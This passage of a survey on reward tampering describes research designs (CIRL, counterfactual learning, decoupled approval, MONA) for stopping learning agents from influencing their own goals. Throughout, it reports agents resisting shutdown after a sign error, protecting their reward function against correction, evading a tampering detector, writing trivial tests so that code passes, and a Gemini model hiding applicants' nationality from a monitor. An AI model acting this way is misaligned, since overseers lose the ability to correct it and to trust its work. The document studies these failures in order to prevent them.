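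A likelihood function can also be wrong without any manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a CIRL agent that misreads a supervisor's action in one situation as a wish to stay there, and so values that situation far too highly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve CIRL games, which also allows the assumption that the human is rational to be relaxed. But the designer still has to supply a more realistic model of the human, and for someone like Bob, whose wants change, it isn't clear which θ that model should describe.

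### What a sign error does to a value learner

An agent that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to accept correction, because it can learn from the correction. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming error can remove that reason. In Carey's simplest game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

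The faulty machine is still uncertain and still takes account of the human's advice. But the risky option now looks better to it than the safe one whichever value is correct, so nothing the human says can change its choice. That choice causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever advice they give.

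Carey then adds an instruction to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty machine ignores it for the same reason. If the programmers hard-code obedience to this instruction, the human can tell the machine to take the safe option, then shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can prevent the instruction from reaching it, the faulty version does so, and the human again expects a loss.

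Giving the machine extra reward for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the extra reward is large, machines that work correctly also shut down and produce nothing. If it equals the reward the machine would otherwise have expected, the machine accepts shutdown when avoiding the instruction would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the instruction when doing so would slightly increase it. Carey considers a small gain just as realistic as a small loss, because the machine might find another use for the shutdown button's hardware.

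These games are consistent with the earlier theorems about CIRL, which assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence. Carey argues that people most need a shutdown button when that assumption has failed. The games include only one error, with numbers chosen to make it harmful, so they don't show how often real errors would have this effect. But the same problem arises whenever the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considers. A designer would make this kind of mistake by writing a likelihood function that leaves out manipulated reactions.

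*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent responds properly to shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the person has noticed something the agent missed.

An agent can also go too far in seeking information. Everitt and colleagues' result allows the agent to make the user's data more informative by any means available. Their example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The household assistant might wake its owner at night to ask about breakfast, or withhold dinner until she has answered a questionnaire. Neither would bias what it learns. If the hidden goal includes her dislike of such treatment, the assistant has some reason to hold back, but only once it has learned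 how much she minds.

### What the person would have said

Another way to keep an agent from influencing its goal is to define the goal by something that never happened. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change it. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function. But you could also tell the agent to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour if you had never switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

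The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a fixed policy, π_safe, and defines the correct goal in each possible world μ by what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) × P(R | h)

As before, h is a complete history and R is a reward function. The comparison agent in the parents gridworld worked this way, using a fixed policy of walking straight to the mother.

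In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, π_safe could be the policy of walking to the user and staying there. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent has explored enough to know how the user makes corrections. The agent can then predict that under π_safe the reward function would have come to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It can't alter that prediction by changing the parameters or avoiding the user. For the household assistant, the fixed policy might be a routine of cooking and cleaning, with no entertainment. The assistant would aim for what its owner would have scored highly after living with that routine, so it would gain nothing by getting her hooked on a game.

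This design doesn't require a designer to specify a likelihood function if the agent can learn the process that produces the user's reactions, and if that process is the same in the real and imagined worlds. But nobody observes the imagined world. A company could run the plain routine in some homes and study the owners' reactions, but they would be different people, and the prediction for any one owner would become less certain the longer she had lived with the real assistant. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the calculation can take a lot of computation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a designer may have to define precisely what counts as "asking" or a "parent", a problem that is still unsolved.

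The agent may also ignore a real correction that the person wouldn't have made under the fixed policy. Suppose the assistant starts throwing away old letters, which it would never have done under that policy, and its owner tells it to stop. She would have had no reason to say this under the fixed policy, so the assistant may give her complaint no weight. A good prediction of her wishes would include her attachment to the letters, but if the prediction leaves this out, the assistant can disregard the complaint that would have revealed the mistake. This is a serious weakness because people often correct an agent when it behaves unexpectedly.

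### Judging the future by today's reward function

An agent has less reason to change its future reward function if that function will never score its present plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for hypothetical machines that could rewrite any part of their own program. Let R_t be the reward function in force at step t and s_t the state of the world then. A standard agent maximises the total of R_t(s_t) over future steps. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's design at step k instead maximises the total of

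R_k(s_t)

so it judges every future state by the function it has now. Sending itself a false update that gives everything the maximum score would no longer help, because R_k would still judge the results.

The agent may still receive genuine updates that change what it pursues. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues compare two agents, one that accounts for such changes when it plans and one that ignores them.

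| | Takes future changes into account | Ignores future changes |
|---|---|---|
| How it plans | Expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has by then | Plans as if today's function would choose all its later actions |
| Incentive regarding the reward function | To protect it from any change | None |
| Behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld | Avoids both the user and the parameter squares, and collects rocks | Doesn't avoid the user or change the parameters, and collects diamonds |
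| Assumptions it needs | The function is private, is uninformative about the world and scores only states | The function is private and scores only states |

The protective agent doesn't tamper with the code, but its behaviour is still bad. It avoids the correction because it would then value diamonds and stop collecting rocks. The AI that showed shareholders false emissions data was protecting its goal in the same way.

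The agent that ignores future changes gets the right result because the user is in its path. It doesn't avoid the user, but it has no reason to seek them out. Like the agent in *cake or death*, it judges the future by its current estimate of what people want, so it may gain nothing by asking them.

A reward function is private if it can't directly affect anything in the world. If others can inspect it, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. A reward function is informative if changing it could reveal something useful about the world, for example through the user's reaction. This gives only the agent that plans for changes a reason to alter the function. A reward function that scores only states can't favour a later reward function for its own sake.

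Engineers may end up with one of these agents without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions an agent actually takes, naturally account for future changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which estimates the value of continuing with the best available action, may naturally ignore them. Which is preferable depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes or about the agent resisting deliberate ones.

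Everitt and colleagues also propose combining this approach with direct or counterfactual learning. The agent would plan for updates to its goal but ignore changes to the process that produces those updates. It would then have no reason to stop its users from replacing a learning process that had started to cause problems.

None of this protects a person whose reactions are the input to today's reward function, as in Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's 2012 remedy for false inputs, which is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. A car that knows its GPS receiver is faulty would earn nothing from a false report of arrival. But the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is the problem the reporter in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was meant to solve. A human rater can't read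 those beliefs without such a tool.

### When any reward might be false

All the designs so far rely on some assumption about how feedback relates to what people want. A theorem in Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper shows why every design needs one. They study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward in some situations, whether because of a faulty sensor, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked channel. They measure each agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best it could have gotten. Without any assumptions limiting the true reward or how it is corrupted, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

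To prove this, they pair every possible world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to hide the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it acts for 100 steps, and an ideal agent could earn 100 in either world. If the agent earns 90 in one world, it earns 10 in the mirror world, so its regrets are 10 and 90. Whatever the agent does, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

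One example is a cleaning robot whose reward jumps to the maximum when it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited a sensor, but given the robot's observations, it is equally possible that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is false, and more time in the shower won't show which is true.

Information from outside the shower might help, so the paper recommends *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, a supervisor could tell the robot what standing in the shower is worth while the robot is in a laboratory where nothing interferes with the message. Learning values from stories also works this way, which is why the researchers consider it safer than CIRL in this respect. They still have to assume that some situations are free of corruption or that only a limited number are affected. But if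 the agent has influenced a person, that person's feedback may be distorted everywhere, including in the laboratory.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a practical training method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. The supervisor scores the queried action by how good its overall consequences would be, so the agent can learn to take the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead.

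Suppose an agent can work or tamper, and currently does each half the time. The supervisor's honest approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback the agent receives at that step.

| How the agent gets feedback | Average score for working | Average score for tampering | Training favours |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| It asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 | Tampering |
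| It asks about a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 | Working |
| It asks about a separately drawn action, but tampering raises only the score for tampering | 1 | 5 | Tampering |

In the second row, half of all questions about either action arrive while the agent is tampering, so both scores rise by 5 and working stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering raises or lowers all scores by the same amount, it has no effect on the average training update in one version of their method. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering or mark it down.

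The third row breaks the assumption behind that result. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and think their assumption is too strong for many real settings. With these numbers, training still favours working as long as the agent tampers less than a tenth of the time, because a question about tampering then rarely comes up while the agent is tampering. They suggest that this might support a weaker guarantee, but they haven't proved one.

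For an agent that learns from people, the assumption separates two kinds of influence. A chatbot that puts its user in a generous mood raises the scores of every possible answer, and decoupling cancels this effect. But if the chatbot convinces the user that flattery is good advice, it raises the score for flattery in particular, which decoupling doesn't correct. Much of the manipulation described in earlier sections is closer to the second kind.

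The researchers tested the method in the REALab room with the apples and the movable blocks that store feedback. They counted an episode as tampering if the agent ever received feedback that differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
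| Approval of the action it took (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action it took (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough measure of accidental contact. The better decoupled agent matched that figure. But most of the fall from 78 per cent came from switching to short-sighted approval, and the rest came from decoupling.

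The detector had seemed almost perfect when the researchers tested it on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. This supports the worry that an adviser rewarded for a warden's silence would learn to evade the warden.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A real person would be slower and less accurate, and might struggle to judge actions whose results they never see.

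### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, also trains an agent on approval one step at a time, but it lets the overseer judge the action the agent actually takes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it at Google DeepMind to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through several steps that wouldn't earn it separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action a in state s only with

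immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where approval is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action will help later on.

Suppose that suggesting an addictive game has no immediate effect but raises the household assistant's score by 2 on each of the next ten evenings. Ordinary training credits the suggestion with 20 points. MONA credits it with a reviewer's rating of it at the time, so the later scores can't reinforce it. This works even if the reviewer doesn't recognise the plan, as long as the suggestion itself doesn't look especially useful.

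Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive, when it acts, to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well.

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which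 makes the setup less natural.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing an English applicant's finances more critically than a Welsh applicant's even when the figures were identical. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing. MONA prevented the model from hiding nationality this way, and the model's decisions no longer depended on it.

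The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's effect, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment was a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects it. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Using the original project's published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network with ordinary training did this in 91.5 per cent of cases, while one trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

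That result used ideal approval, calculated from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval that a simple program had learned from examples. The best agent still never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most weren't repeated. These runs show that learned approval can be too weak to teach the task, but they provide little evidence about whether it would be safe after full training.

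### What approval may depend on

MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on what the agent's action led to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by basing approval on the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The model being trained then learned to hide the nationality in a way that influenced the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Consulting outside experts could also bring it back. If the overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the prediction. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

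This conflicts with a remedy from an earlier section. Liang and colleagues made their shopping chatbots more honest by showing raters a simulated outcome before they gave a rating. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such hindsight can help against a one-step problem like flattery, but gives an agent a reason to arrange the outcomes that raters will see. Both may be right about their own cases, since an assistant used by one person for months can arrange far more than a chatbot can in a simulated purchase. A designer would have to decide which danger is greater in each product.

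MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as giving a sycophantic answer or writing code that contains the expected outputs of the tests. Engineers therefore have to make each step small enough for someone to judge, which gets harder as agents become able to do more in one step. Longer planning tends to improve performance, but in Camera Dropbox it also brought back the cheating. An agent trained with MONA is also unlikely to discover good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Training on those players' approval would have discouraged it. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more worthwhile once agents could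 cheat in ways that monitors miss.

### Comparing the designs

Each design blocks a particular path from the agent's actions to its reward. The table's last column gives the most demanding test among the studies described here.

| Design | Incentive it removes | Assumption it needs | What can still go wrong | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL and direct learning | To push the person's reactions towards an easier goal | A correct model of how reactions depend on wants, including manipulated reactions | Errors the agent can't represent, and pressing the person for information | Small simulated games |
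| Counterfactual learning | To change the goal by changing what the person says | A good prediction of what the person would have said | Ignoring real corrections | A gridworld |
| Current reward function, ignoring future changes | To change the reward function or prevent corrections to it | The function is private and scores only states | Manipulating people whose reactions are its input, and not asking questions | Analysis of a gridworld |
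| Decoupled approval | To raise all feedback at once | Tampering affects every score equally, and approval is accurate | Persuading the person that a particular kind of action is good | A simulated 3D world |
| MONA | To set up undeserved rewards for later | Approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes | Flattery and other one-step manipulation, and weaker performance | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Some of the designs complement each other. MONA doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the approval for its current step, but decoupling would remove part of the incentive to do so. Neither stops an agent from persuading people that its favoured kind of answer is best. Direct and counterfactual learning address that, but only if the agent has an accurate model of the person.

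Of these designs, only MONA has been tested on a language model, and that model is now old. Each episode in the experiments lasted two steps, and automated graders scored the results. The decoupled approval study also used an automated supervisor. The agents in both studies therefore had no human rater to persuade, and the experiments don't show how either method would perform with a current chatbot that spends months talking to the person whose reactions train it.
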